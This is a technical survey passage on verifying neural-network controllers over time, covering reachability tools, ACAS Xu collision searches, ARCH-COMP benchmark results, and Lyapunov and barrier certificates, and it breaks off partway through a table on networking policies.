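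*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) identifies this accumulation of error as an open challenge and suggests computing the reachable set for several steps at once. Linear bounds reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Rober, Everett and colleagues found this in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), when they computed backwards from an unsafe set. Splitting the set of possible previous states gave them tighter bounds for the step they were analysing, but to go back another step, they had to replace those bounds with looser ones that held over the whole set they had just computed. Further splitting of this kind could not reduce the error below a certain level. Splitting the unsafe set too reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten for the same computation time.

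### The wrapping effect

Error can also build up without any network or non-linearity. Suppose the state has two variables and each step rotates it by 45° around the origin. A square of starting states stays the same size as it turns. But if the verifier stores only a range for each variable, it has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one, which is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates this larger square, including the added corners, and the verifier encloses the result in a still larger one. After eight steps, the real states are back where they started, but the verifier's square is 16 times as wide as the original.

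This is the wrapping effect, and smaller steps make it worse in this example. With 10° rotations, a full turn takes 36 steps and the square becomes about 200 times as wide. As the angle approaches zero, the growth in width over a full turn approaches a factor of e^(2π), or about 535.

Here the verifier loses the relationship between two state variables, rather than between the state and the action as in the previous example. A zonotope or star set can rotate with the states, so it encloses them exactly in this example. But relaxing 20 unstable neurons at each of 100 steps would add 2,000 error terms to a zonotope. The verifier may then have to replace it with a simpler set to keep the computation manageable, which brings back some of the wrapping.

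### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. This proof covers only single decisions. It does not show that the aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how they move after each piece of advice and on what the networks advise next.

A long enough list of properties of single decisions could in principle imply that no collision occurs, but nobody has such a list. Aviation standards normally divide a system's safety requirement into requirements for each component. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, argue that this is usually impossible for a neural network, because the only description of its correct behaviour is a set of examples. They therefore analyse the whole loop,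 although their ACAS Xu model fixes both aircraft's speeds and assumes they fly at the same altitude.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the loop safe over its full range of speeds and angles. They made the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows the advice immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

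Their method avoids analysing the network's layers. It rounds the state to a grid before running the network, which then behaves like a large lookup table. The search works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Divide the unsafe states into small sets, using steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°. This gives 1,267,200 sets, including the possible previous advice and whether the vertical separation is changing.
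2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. The motion is linear while the turn rate is fixed, so this takes one matrix multiplication.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell that overlaps these earlier states, and keep only the cells where they give the advice that leads to the set.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. In the second case, there is a path from a valid start to a collision.

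Because this path belongs to the system with rounding, Bak and Tran replay its start on the original networks. If no collision occurs, they make the grid finer and search again. They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. The paper describes four:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Other aircraft's speed (ft/s) | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | The system advises a turn as soon as the other aircraft is in range, but the turn does not prevent the collision |
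| 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | The aircraft is already clear, but the system turns it back into the other's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | The system keeps advising a right turn in the final seconds |
| 111 | 390 | 159 s | The advice switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

In the second case, the collision would not have happened without the system. It gave more than 50 right-turn advisories in a row, which turned the aircraft by almost 90°. The switch in the fourth case occurs when the angle to the other aircraft passes from −180° to 180°. These angles represent the same direction but are far apart as network inputs, and Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.

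Random simulations under the same assumptions produced an average of about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation changed. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no collision involved the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. Simulation alone would therefore have shown that the system was unsafe, but not that collisions could occur at such high speeds.

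The search found no path to a collision for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It applies only to the system with rounding, so the original networks could still cause a collision in that range. The method is practical because the rounded state has only five variables, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

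## How far can current tools follow a policy through time?

Bak and Tran could search backwards through the ACAS Xu loop because its rounded state has only five variables. Most closed-loop tools over-approximate the set of states reachable after each step instead of using a grid over the whole state space.

Akinwande and colleagues divide these tools into two families. Propagative tools represent the set of states with a formula and use the policy and the dynamics to update it one step at a time. Combinatorial tools write the policy and the dynamics as constraints, then use a MILP solver to find the largest and smallest possible values of each state variable.

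One step of a small system is enough to compare them. Suppose a vehicle's speed v is between 0 and 2. Drag reduces the speed by v²/4 at each step, and a policy with one ReLU brakes when the speed is above 1:

v' = v − v²/4 − ½·ReLU(v − 1)

The next speed v' is largest at v = 1 and smallest at v = 0, so its exact range is 0 to 0.75.

### Pushing a set forward

With plain intervals, v lies between 0 and 2, the drag between 0 and 1, and the braking between 0 and 0.5. Combining them gives a range of −1.5 to 2 for v', because interval arithmetic doesn't account for all three depending on the same speed. The tool immrax also uses intervals, but it can get a tighter range by tracking whether a quantity rises or falls with each variable. For example, v − v²/4 increases over the whole range, so it lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting the braking gives −0.5 to 1. For the policy, immrax uses CROWN's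 linear bounds.

Other tools keep a formula. We can write the speed as v = 1 + e, where e is an error term between −1 and 1. The drag is then 1/4 + e/2 + e²/4. Enclosing the ReLU between two parallel lines, as a zonotope does, gives a braking term of e/4 + 1/8 + f/8, where f is a new error term. Subtracting both from v leaves

v' = 5/8 + e/4 − e²/4 − f/8

An ordinary zonotope can contain only multiples of error terms, so e² has to be replaced with an independent quantity between 0 and 1, which gives a range of 0 to 1. A polynomial zonotope can also contain powers and products of error terms, so it keeps the link between e and e². Since e/4 − e²/4 is at most 1/16, the range narrows to 0 to 0.8125.

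CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the policy and the dynamics. POLAR uses Taylor models, which are polynomials with a remainder interval, for both. In both tools, an error term from the state carries through to the command, where it can cancel. CROWN-Reach uses linear bound propagation for the policy network and Taylor models for the dynamics. This lets it handle larger networks, but it has to work with two representations at every step.

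### Turning a step into a mixed-integer program

OVERT, the method of Sidrane and colleagues, encloses each curved function between piecewise-linear bounds. For the drag, we can split the range of v at 1. On each half, the chord is an upper bound on v²/4 and the tangent at the midpoint is a lower bound, and the gap between them is 1/16 everywhere. The program needs one binary variable to choose the half and another to represent the ReLU exactly. The solver finds that v' lies between 0 and 0.8125.

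The upper limit happens to match the polynomial zonotope's, but here a user can tighten it as far as necessary by using more pieces, which requires more binary variables. Using four pieces instead of two lowers the limit to 0.766, and each further doubling cuts the remaining error to a quarter.

Many machines have dynamics in which variables multiply each other, such as the v·cos θ of a moving car. OVERT has to break such a term into functions of one variable. A newer tool, OvertPoly, uses an abstraction introduced in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) to enclose a function of several variables directly. For v·cos θ, it places a grid over the ranges of v and θ, divides each rectangle into triangles, and assigns a low and a high value to every grid point. The low values define a surface of flat triangles below the function, the high values define one above it, and a MILP can encode the space between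 them. *Polyhedral Enclosures* reports that OvertPoly performs better on its benchmarks than CORA and OVERTVerify, the verifier built on OVERT.

### One step at a time or several at once

Concrete reachability starts each step from the ranges computed for the previous one. This keeps each problem small, but it discards every relationship between the state variables and between one step and the next. Symbolic reachability instead puts several steps into a single problem, so the state after step two remains a function of the initial state.

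In the 45° rotation example from the previous section, two concrete steps produce a square twice as wide as the original. A symbolic query over both steps gives the correct width, because two 45° turns map the square onto itself.

A tool must run the concrete query before the symbolic one, because it cannot bound a curved function at step two without some range for the state there. The symbolic query also grows with every step it includes, so in the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues split long horizons into blocks. For a car model with a 50-step horizon, they ran four symbolic blocks of ten steps and one of seven, and covered the last three steps by working backwards from the target.

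### Branch and bound over the whole loop: CLIPPER

In a September 2026 preprint, Akinwande and colleagues present CLIPPER, a tool that replaces the MILP with the method that wins the network verification competitions, linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

Bound propagation needs one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound on each non-linear part, over a box of inputs. CLIPPER starts from OvertPoly's triangulated surfaces and places one plane below the lower surface and another above the upper one. Any slope gives a sound bound if the plane is shifted far enough, so gradient descent can tune the slopes, as in α-CROWN. In the braking example, a line with slope ½ below the two-piece bound on the drag gives v' ≤ 0.8125, the same limit as the MILP but without binary variables. In general, a single plane is looser than the surface it replaces.

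The whole loop then becomes one large network, in which some nodes are neurons and others are pieces of the dynamics. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the problem in two ways:

- It can split a neuron's pre-activation range, as verifiers of single networks do.
- It can split the range of a state variable at any step, which tightens the bounds on every part of the dynamics that depends on that variable.

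For the second kind of split, the new bounds hold only for trajectories that pass through the chosen part of the range. CLIPPER therefore restarts the concrete analysis from each part separately and propagates bounds over the remaining steps.

A verifier analyzing a single decision can split only the inputs or the neurons, but one following a policy through time can also split in the middle of the horizon. To measure the benefit, Akinwande and colleagues gave CLIPPER a budget of 96 cases and compared it with a version that could split only the initial states. With mid-horizon splitting, the final sets were 1.4 times smaller for a car model and 1.7 times smaller for a rotating rigid body, but the analysis took 15% to 25% longer.

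A more careful alternative to the single planes breaks v·cos θ into simple functions and bounds each separately. In a test on the car model, its set after 15 steps was 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long to compute. CLIPPER uses the faster single planes and relies on splitting to recover precision.

### Results on the ARCH-COMP systems

The usual test set for these tools comes from ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) presents the 2025 edition, in which five tools took part. The report on the next edition, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), followed in July 2026.

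Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 instances from the 2025 edition, which cover nine systems. The table gives the time in seconds for four of the tools. "Fail" means an error or a set too loose to be useful, and "n/a" means the tool does not support the instance. An asterisk marks a property that appears to be false, in which case the time is for computing the reachable sets.

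| Instance | State variables | Hidden layers of the policy | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 ReLU | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 (cart with a rotating arm) | 4 | 3 × 100 ReLU | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 3 × 20 sigmoid | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | n/a |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 3 × 20 ReLU, tanh output | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | n/a |
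| Unicycle (car model) | 4 | 1 × 500 ReLU | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | fail | 3,941 |
| Single pendulum* | 2 | 2 × 25 ReLU | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 ReLU | 20 | 14.6 | fail | 61.1 | n/a |
| Attitude control (rigid body) | 6 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 30 | 3.5 | fail | 20.0 | n/a |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 50 | fail | fail | fail | n/a |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 tanh | 40 | fail | fail | fail | n/a |
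| Navigation 1 | 4 | 2 × 64 ReLU, tanh output | 30 | 865 | 265 | fail | n/a |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 2 × 64 ReLU, tanh output | 30 | 106 | 7.4 | fail | n/a |

CLIPPER solved ten instances, CORA eight and immrax seven. OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach solved four each. These counts include the four false properties, where "solved" means only that the tool computed reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties and CORA proved five, so CLIPPER's lead in proofs is one instance, the rigid body. immrax, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify proved three each, and CROWN-Reach proved one.

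CLIPPER's largest improvement is over the MILP tools. On Unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, OvertPoly more than an hour and OVERTVerify about four and a half hours. But CORA took only 13 seconds, and it produced the smallest final set on six of the 12 instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. OvertPoly also did worse in this comparison than in its own paper, and was faster than CORA on only one of the four instances it supports.

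Several features of this comparison favour CLIPPER. CLIPPER's developers ran the comparison, and the work is a preprint. The table covers only benchmarks that CLIPPER supports. It also includes only three of the five 2025 entrants, because the other two do not allow analysis in discrete time. However, Akinwande and colleagues did check the other tools' settings against those used in the competition, and they reran CORA on every instance after finding that their first configuration had made its sets too large.

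The tools also analysed a simplified version of each machine, in which Euler's method replaces continuous motion with discrete steps and holds every rate of change constant during each step. A proof about this version does not cover the states between steps, and it applies to the real machine only if someone also bounds the error of Euler's method.

That error can be large. For TORA 1, the preprint lists a step of one second, and the property is that every state variable stays between −2 and 2. At the middle of the starting region, the cart has position 0.65 and velocity −0.65. The listed equations then put it at positions 0, −1.33 and −2.65 after one, two and three steps. The policy cannot prevent this, because its torque takes four steps to affect the cart's position, so the property is false for the system as listed. With continuous motion, the cart would stay within 1.2 of the centre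 during those three seconds. Five tools certified the property, most likely because they all used a shorter step than the preprint lists.

### Why two systems defeated every tool

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which can each start anywhere in a range 0.8 wide, and the tools have to follow it for 50 steps. Airplane also has 12 variables, but its horizon is only 20 steps and its property is false, so nobody has proved a property of a 12-variable system in this comparison.

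The difficulty of spacecraft docking is more surprising, since it has four state variables and linear dynamics. The policy is fairly large, with 512 tanh neurons, and the starting region is wide. The property also leaves little room for error. It limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 plus a small multiple of its distance from the target. At the nearest corner of the starting region, the limit is 0.403, and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. An over-approximation that overstates the speed by 2% there makes the proof fail.

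### Working backwards

When there are disturbances, the set that a backward analysis computes depends on the target. If the target is the unsafe region, the analysis has to find every state that *may* reach it, so a set that is too large is still sound. If the target is the goal, the analysis has to find states that *must* reach it whatever the disturbances, so the computed set can leave out some of these states but can't include any others.

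Running a network backwards is awkward because many inputs can give the same output. A verifier also needs a range of inputs to bound the neurons or the dynamics, but the backward calculation is meant to find those inputs. Domain refinement solves this second problem by starting with the whole operating region as the input range, then repeating the calculation with each result as the next range.

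The policy from the previous section that halves the state, u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) with x' = x + u, is a convenient example. Suppose the target is x' between 0.4 and 0.5, so the correct answer is x between 0.8 and 1. If we relax both ReLUs to triangles and start with x between −4 and 4, the successive answers are:

1. −0.8 to 2
2. 0.32 to 1.22
3. 0.8 to 1

After the second round, x can only be positive, so both neurons are stable and the third round is exact.

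Akinwande and colleagues extend this idea to curved dynamics in the FABRIC paper, using OvertPoly's enclosures and a MILP. They went back five steps from the unsafe region and compared their method with an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP. For the smallest of three Unicycle policies, HyBReach-MILP took 5,501 seconds and returned a set with a volume of 1,840. The new method returned a volume of 151 in 61 seconds without refinement, and 40 in 1,898 seconds with it. On the rigid body, refinement reduced the volume from 25,700 to 125.

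Sets of states that are guaranteed to reach the goal are harder to compute. The best of the three methods samples states from the larger set, keeps those that reach the goal, fits a box inside them and then checks the box with a forward analysis. It took two to three minutes for five steps of Unicycle and about an hour and a half for the rigid body. BURNS, an earlier tool, found no usable set for either system.

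FABRIC computes sets forward for most of the horizon and backward for the last few steps, then compares the resulting sets. The forward set has to lie inside the set of states that must reach the goal for the reach property, and it cannot overlap the set of states that may reach the unsafe region for the avoid property.

| System (largest policy) | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | FABRIC, both properties |
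|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3 s | 26 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Rigid body | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

One forward run checks both properties, whereas FABRIC needs a separate backward run for each. Working backwards saved time on Unicycle but took twice as long on the rigid body, where computing the set of states that must reach the goal is slow.

### Exact sets for recurrent policies

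Zhang and Xu use hybrid zonotopes, which work for analysis both forward and backward in time. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with extra terms that can only be −1 or 1, plus linear equations that link the terms. Each combination of values for the binary terms describes one flat-sided piece, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent all the pieces of a ReLU network's reachable set exactly.

One method builds a set of pairs, each made up of an initial state and the state it leads to after t steps. Keeping only the pairs that begin in the starting region gives the forward reachable set, and keeping only those that end in the unsafe region gives the initial states that lead there.

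Each unstable ReLU adds one binary term, four continuous terms and three equations to the description of the exact set. The main example is a system of two carts joined by springs, with four state variables. One small recurrent network models the carts and another models the controller, with 12 memory units in total. The number of unstable ReLUs rose from three at the second time step to nine at the fifth, so the exact set had up to 512 pieces by then. Keeping only two binary terms and relaxing the other unstable ReLUs gave a larger set.

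The backward calculation found starting states from which the carts reach a chosen unsafe region at the fifth time step. Because a network replaces the carts' real equations, the result is only as accurate as that network's model of the real carts. Zhang and Xu do not give running times, and the example is too short to show how the method would behave over 50 steps.

### Which factor limits which tool?

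For small policies, the dynamics make analysis harder than the network does. CLIPPER never split a neuron in any of the ARCH-COMP instances, because splitting a state variable always had a larger expected improvement. On Unicycle, only seven of the policy's 500 ReLUs were unstable in the first pass.

The FABRIC timings also depended far more on the system being controlled than on the size of the policy. Akinwande and colleagues trained policies with half, equal and double the number of neurons in the competition's versions. Quadrupling the neurons, from the smallest policies to the largest, made forward analysis only 3% slower for the rigid body and 2.2 times slower for Unicycle. By comparison, twenty steps of TORA took two to three seconds, while ten steps of the rigid body took more than an hour and a half. TORA has a single nonlinear term, the sine of one angle, whereas the rigid body's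 equations contain many products of its six variables.

The main limit on the MILP tools is the number of binary variables, which grows with the number of curved terms, unstable neurons and steps covered at once. The tools also need ReLU policies, so they can't handle seven of the 12 ARCH-COMP instances. Airplane has a ReLU policy, but its 12 state variables and six commands make the MILP too large for either tool.

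For propagative tools, the main limit is how well their sets fit the reachable states. immrax could divide the starting region into smaller parts but still failed on Unicycle and both Navigation instances, in which a vehicle turns and the set of states turns with it. CLIPPER also reports its sets as boxes and needs extra splits to offset the wrapping, which probably explains why CORA is faster on these three. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can turn with the vehicle, but Akinwande and colleagues argue that they require too much computation as the state and the network grow. The evidence for this is thin, since CORA failed on the rigid body but succeeded on cruise control, and both have six variables.

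The network becomes the bottleneck when the policy works from camera images. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system with only two state variables, distance and speed, and linear dynamics. One convolutional network generates an image from the distance, and another computes how hard to brake. Earlier work had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided, because it could not analyse more than three steps at once. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these using 120 GPU-hours. A simple argument about stopping distances, which does not analyse the network, was enough for 1,105 of those 1,116. The other 2,752 cells remain undecided, and the team expects them to require splitting neurons.

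Verification times can differ even when network size and system dynamics are the same. The two Navigation policies have the same architecture and control the same robot, but the second was trained to resist small changes to its inputs. Verifying the second was eight times faster than verifying the first with CLIPPER, and 36 times faster with CORA.

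## Can the policy or the proof be designed to avoid the difficulty?

The two Navigation policies showed that training can make a policy much easier to verify, so an engineer who has not yet chosen a policy can make ease of verification a design goal. Another option is to keep the network and prove a condition on a single step instead of a property of a whole trajectory.

### A linear rule for each region

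With an ordinary ReLU network, the verifier has to find the linear regions itself. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, fix the regions before training. They divide the state space into a grid of boxes and give each box its own linear rule. With two state variables, the command is

a = b + c1·x1 + c2·x2

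A network sets b, c1 and c2 using only the position of the box, not the exact state, so the coefficients are the same everywhere in the box.

The whole construction still maps a state to a command, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train it. Tian and colleagues use DDPG, an algorithm that adjusts the policy to increase the future reward estimated by a second network. After training, they feed one state from each box into the network and record the coefficients. This takes less than 0.05 seconds, and the resulting list of rules is exactly equivalent to the network.

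Neighbouring rules can give different commands where their boxes meet. In a worked example with four boxes, the command at the common corner ranges from −0.17 to −0.30, depending on which rule applies. Such jumps could make a policy sensitive to sensor noise, but when Tian and colleagues added random noise to the state, the reward fell about as fast as it did for ordinary networks.

A verifier no longer needs to relax the policy, but it still has to enclose the dynamics. The table gives verification times in seconds for some of the 26 instances. POLAR and Verisig 2.0 analysed ordinary networks trained for the same tasks.

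| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Linear rules | POLAR | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 2 × 20 ReLU | 2.1 | 3 | n/a |
| B5 | 3 | 3 × 100 tanh | 3.2 | 38 | 157 |
| B5 | 3 | 4 × 200 tanh | 3.3 | 157 | 1,443 |
| CartPole | 4 | 3 × 64 tanh | 151 | fail | fail |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 tanh | 1,054 | fail | fail |

The reported speed-up of up to 438 times comes from the third row and is measured against Verisig 2.0 on one processor core. With 20 cores, Verisig 2.0 was 58 times slower than the new method, and POLAR was 48 times slower. On ReLU networks with two layers of 20 neurons, the new method was only 1.4 to 4.7 times faster than POLAR. Enlarging the network hardly changes the verification time for the linear rules, because the verifier never analyses the network.

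These figures compare analyses of different policies, and some of the new policies were very simple. A single box was enough for B1 and for the quadrotor, so the quadrotor's policy was one linear function for each command. Its verification shows that the task doesn't need a non-linear policy, at least to reach the reward that Tian and colleagues required. CartPole needed 16 boxes. For a task with 12 state variables, a grid with three intervals per variable would have 531,441 boxes.

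The loss in reward appears small, since the learning curves are close to those of ordinary networks. But the experiment partly guarantees this, because Tian and colleagues kept refining the grid until the policy reached a preset reward. Training took 6% to 30% longer on the four tasks with published times.

### Training the network for the verifier

A less drastic change keeps an ordinary network and penalizes each unstable neuron during training. If a neuron's pre-activation ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the penalty could be −l·u, which falls to zero when either bound reaches zero. In the two-neuron network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so each contributes 4. Adding 2 to a neuron's pre-activation would keep the neuron always on and remove its penalty.

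But a network whose neurons are all stable over an input region is linear there, so a policy that must react differently across a wide region needs some unstable neurons. In the braking policy ReLU(60 − d)/40, for example, the neuron has to switch at 60 metres, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this would ruin the policy. Stability training is therefore most useful when the input region is small, or when some neurons switch without affecting the function, as in the Relusplitter networks.

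Training can also target the verifier's bound directly. Suppose the two-neuron network has an adjustable output weight w, so that y = w(h1 + h2), and training penalises any upper bound above 2.5. At w = 1, the true maximum is 2, which is already within the limit, but bound propagation gives 3. Training then reduces w to 0.83, which lowers the bound to 2.5 but also lowers the true maximum to 1.67, shrinking the policy's output range by a sixth.

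Splitting the input region during training reduces this loss. With four smaller squares, the bounds prove the limit at w = 1, so the penalty is zero and the weights don't change. Li and colleagues describe a version for control that keeps a list of boxes covering the state space, trains on the bound for each box, and splits boxes where the bound does not improve enough. Gradient descent can improve these linear bounds because they are differentiable functions of the weights.

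### Copying the policy into a decision tree

VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. The tree controls the agent while the network labels each visited state with the action the network would have taken. The tree learns from these labels, with more weight on states where a wrong action would reduce reward more.

A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, so each leaf covers a box of inputs and assigns one action to all of them. To check a property of one decision, a verifier looks at each leaf that overlaps the input region. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 checks, and the verifier doesn't have to consider combinations of neurons.

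The cost is that a tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. Suppose the network brakes when x1 + x2 > 0, with both inputs between −1 and 1. A tree that divides the square into n columns and uses the best threshold in each still disagrees with the network on 1/(4n) of the square. Reducing the disagreement to 1% takes 25 columns, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 250. Continuous commands make the problem worse. For the quadrotor, Tian and colleagues found that a grid with a constant command in each box needed 412 boxes to reach the reward that one linear rule achieved. (A tree can choose its boxes more freely than a grid, so it might need fewer.)

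Tian and colleagues also point out that extraction does not guarantee that the tree and the network are equivalent. A proof about the tree therefore applies to the agent only if the tree controls the agent.

### Replacing a trajectory with one step

The methods so far simplify the policy. A proof can also avoid following the policy through time. The simplest way is to find an inductive invariant, a set of states with three properties:

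- it contains every starting state;
- it contains no unsafe state;
- every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set.

Suppose the closed loop is x' = 0.5x, the starting states lie between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if it is more than 2 away from zero. The interval from −1 to 1 is an inductive invariant, because halving a number in that interval gives another number in it. This one check proves safety for unlimited time, even though no algorithm can decide every such question.

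A Lyapunov function also proves that the system approaches its target. It assigns each state a number V(x), often compared to energy, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. For x' = 0.5x and V(x) = x², the left-hand side is 0.25x², so the condition holds with κ = 0.75. The energy falls to a quarter at every step, and after T steps it is 0.25ᵀ times its original value. The states from which a system reaches its target are called its region of attraction.

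A barrier function h separates safe states from unsafe ones. It is zero or positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. When h(x) ≥ 0, it must also satisfy

h(x') ≥ (1 − α)·h(x)

for some α between 0 and 1, so it can never become negative. With h(x) = 1 − V(x) = 1 − x², the next value is 1 − 0.25x², which is at least h(x), so the condition holds. A barrier function does not show that the system makes progress. The loop x' = −x also satisfies the condition with this h, but it jumps between x and −x forever.

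Li and colleagues extend the Lyapunov condition to disturbances by letting each disturbance w add a limited amount to the energy. For x' = 0.5x + w, with w between −0.5 and 0.5, we can use

(0.5x + w)² ≤ 0.5x² + 2w²

If x² is at most 1, both terms on the right are at most 0.5, so the next state also lies between −1 and 1. This bound is exact, since x = 1 and w = 0.5 lead back to 1.

### When the certificate is a network

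Invariants, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions are all certificates. For a complicated system, nobody may know a suitable formula for V, so researchers often train a network to represent it. If π is the policy and f is the dynamics, the Lyapunov condition becomes

V(f(x, π(x))) − (1 − κ)·V(x) ≤ 0

The non-linearity returns in this expression, which contains the policy, the dynamics and two copies of the certificate V. If the policy has 300 neurons and V has 100, the verifier has to analyse 500 neurons together. Unrolling the policy for 20 steps would involve 6,000 neurons, and the proof would cover only those 20 steps.

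The condition is also hard to check near the target, where both terms approach zero. Take x' = 0.5x and V(x) = x² again, with κ = 0.1. Suppose a verifier uses the exact dynamics but bounds the two terms separately on an interval from a to b. The proof succeeds if 0.25b² ≤ 0.9a², so b can be at most about 1.9 times a. Eleven intervals can cover the range from 0.001 to 1, but no interval that starts at zero satisfies the inequality, however short.

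Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, deal with this partly by making the verifier more likely to split at the target. Li and colleagues allow a small numerical tolerance in discrete time and leave out a small neighbourhood of the target in continuous time. The continuous-time proof then shows that the system enters this neighbourhood and stays there, but not that it reaches the target.

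Another difficulty is choosing where the condition has to hold. Verifiers work on boxes, so earlier methods required the energy to fall everywhere in a box. They then certified only the largest region of the form V(x) < ρ that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues require each state in the box to satisfy at least one of two conditions:

- the energy falls by the required factor and the next state is still in the box;
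- V(x) ≥ ρ.

The verifier can therefore ignore a state outside the region being certified, even if the energy rises there. The region can also extend to the sides of the box. In an example with two state variables, each step multiplies both by 0.9, and V is the sum of their squares. The earlier method certifies a disc that covers 79% of the square, while the new condition certifies the whole square. With eight variables, the earlier method would certify a ball that fills only 1.6% of the box.

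### Training the policy and the certificate together

If the policy is not fixed, training can adjust it and the certificate until they satisfy the condition together. The usual method is a loop:

1. Train both on a set of sample states.
2. Search the whole region for a state that violates the condition.
3. If there is one, add it to the samples and return to step 1.

For example, suppose x' = x + u, V(x) = x², κ = 0.1 and the policy is u = −kx. With k = 2.5, the state x = 1 moves to −1.5, and V rises from 1 to 2.25. Training on this counterexample lowers k to about 1.95, where (1 − k)² falls to 0.9 and the condition holds for every x.

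Under Yang and colleagues' condition, training could also succeed trivially by shrinking the certified region until it is nearly empty. To prevent this, they choose states that the region should contain and add a penalty for each one left out. They also penalise large weights, which makes the networks easier to bound.

Earlier methods often ran an exact solver in step 2, which took a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues use a gradient-based attack throughout training and verify the result with α,β-CROWN afterwards. The attack can miss violations, but this does not affect soundness because only the final verification counts as a proof.

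| System | Dimensions | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours |

In the third and fifth rows, the policy does not observe the full state, so another network estimates it. The proof has to cover the estimation error as well as the state, which doubles the number of dimensions for the pendulum. The pendulum's motor was also weaker than in earlier work. Its torque limit was one third of the maximum torque from gravity, while the earlier limit was more than eight times that maximum.

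In Yang and colleagues' plots for the pendulum and path tracking, their certified region contains those of all the earlier methods they compared. They also used α,β-CROWN to check policies from DITL, an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming. On a six-dimensional aircraft model, this took 217 seconds, compared with 1,935 for DITL's own verifier. While preparing this comparison, they found that DITL's code had skipped parts of the region it was meant to check, and a corrected version failed on the aircraft model.

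More recent work trains against the verifier's bounds instead of relying only on counterexamples. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) applies this to a controller and Lyapunov function trained together. In their May 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues report that a planar quadrotor model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. They also say that counterexample training usually needs a carefully designed starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify.

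### Networking policies and k-induction

Policies that manage computer networks are good candidates for these methods because they tend to be small and have inputs chosen by experts. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a verification tool for such policies. It makes k copies of the policy's neural network, links them with constraints on how the inputs can change, and uses Marabou to search for a violation within k steps.

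One of their policies, Aurora, controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs describe delays and packet loss over the last ten intervals. At each step, the oldest measurements drop out and new ones arrive, so most of the next input is already known. The original network used tanh, which Marabou did not support, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. The retrained network earned rewards similar to the original's.

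They also tested Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, and DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a computer cluster.

| Policy | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | does not keep the same rate forever when conditions are excellent | no violation for k up to 10 |
| Aurora | eventually sends faster when conditions are excellent | violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | slows down when packet loss is high | violated at k = 1 |
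| Aurora | eventually slows down if packet loss stays high | no violation for k up to 8, then timeout |
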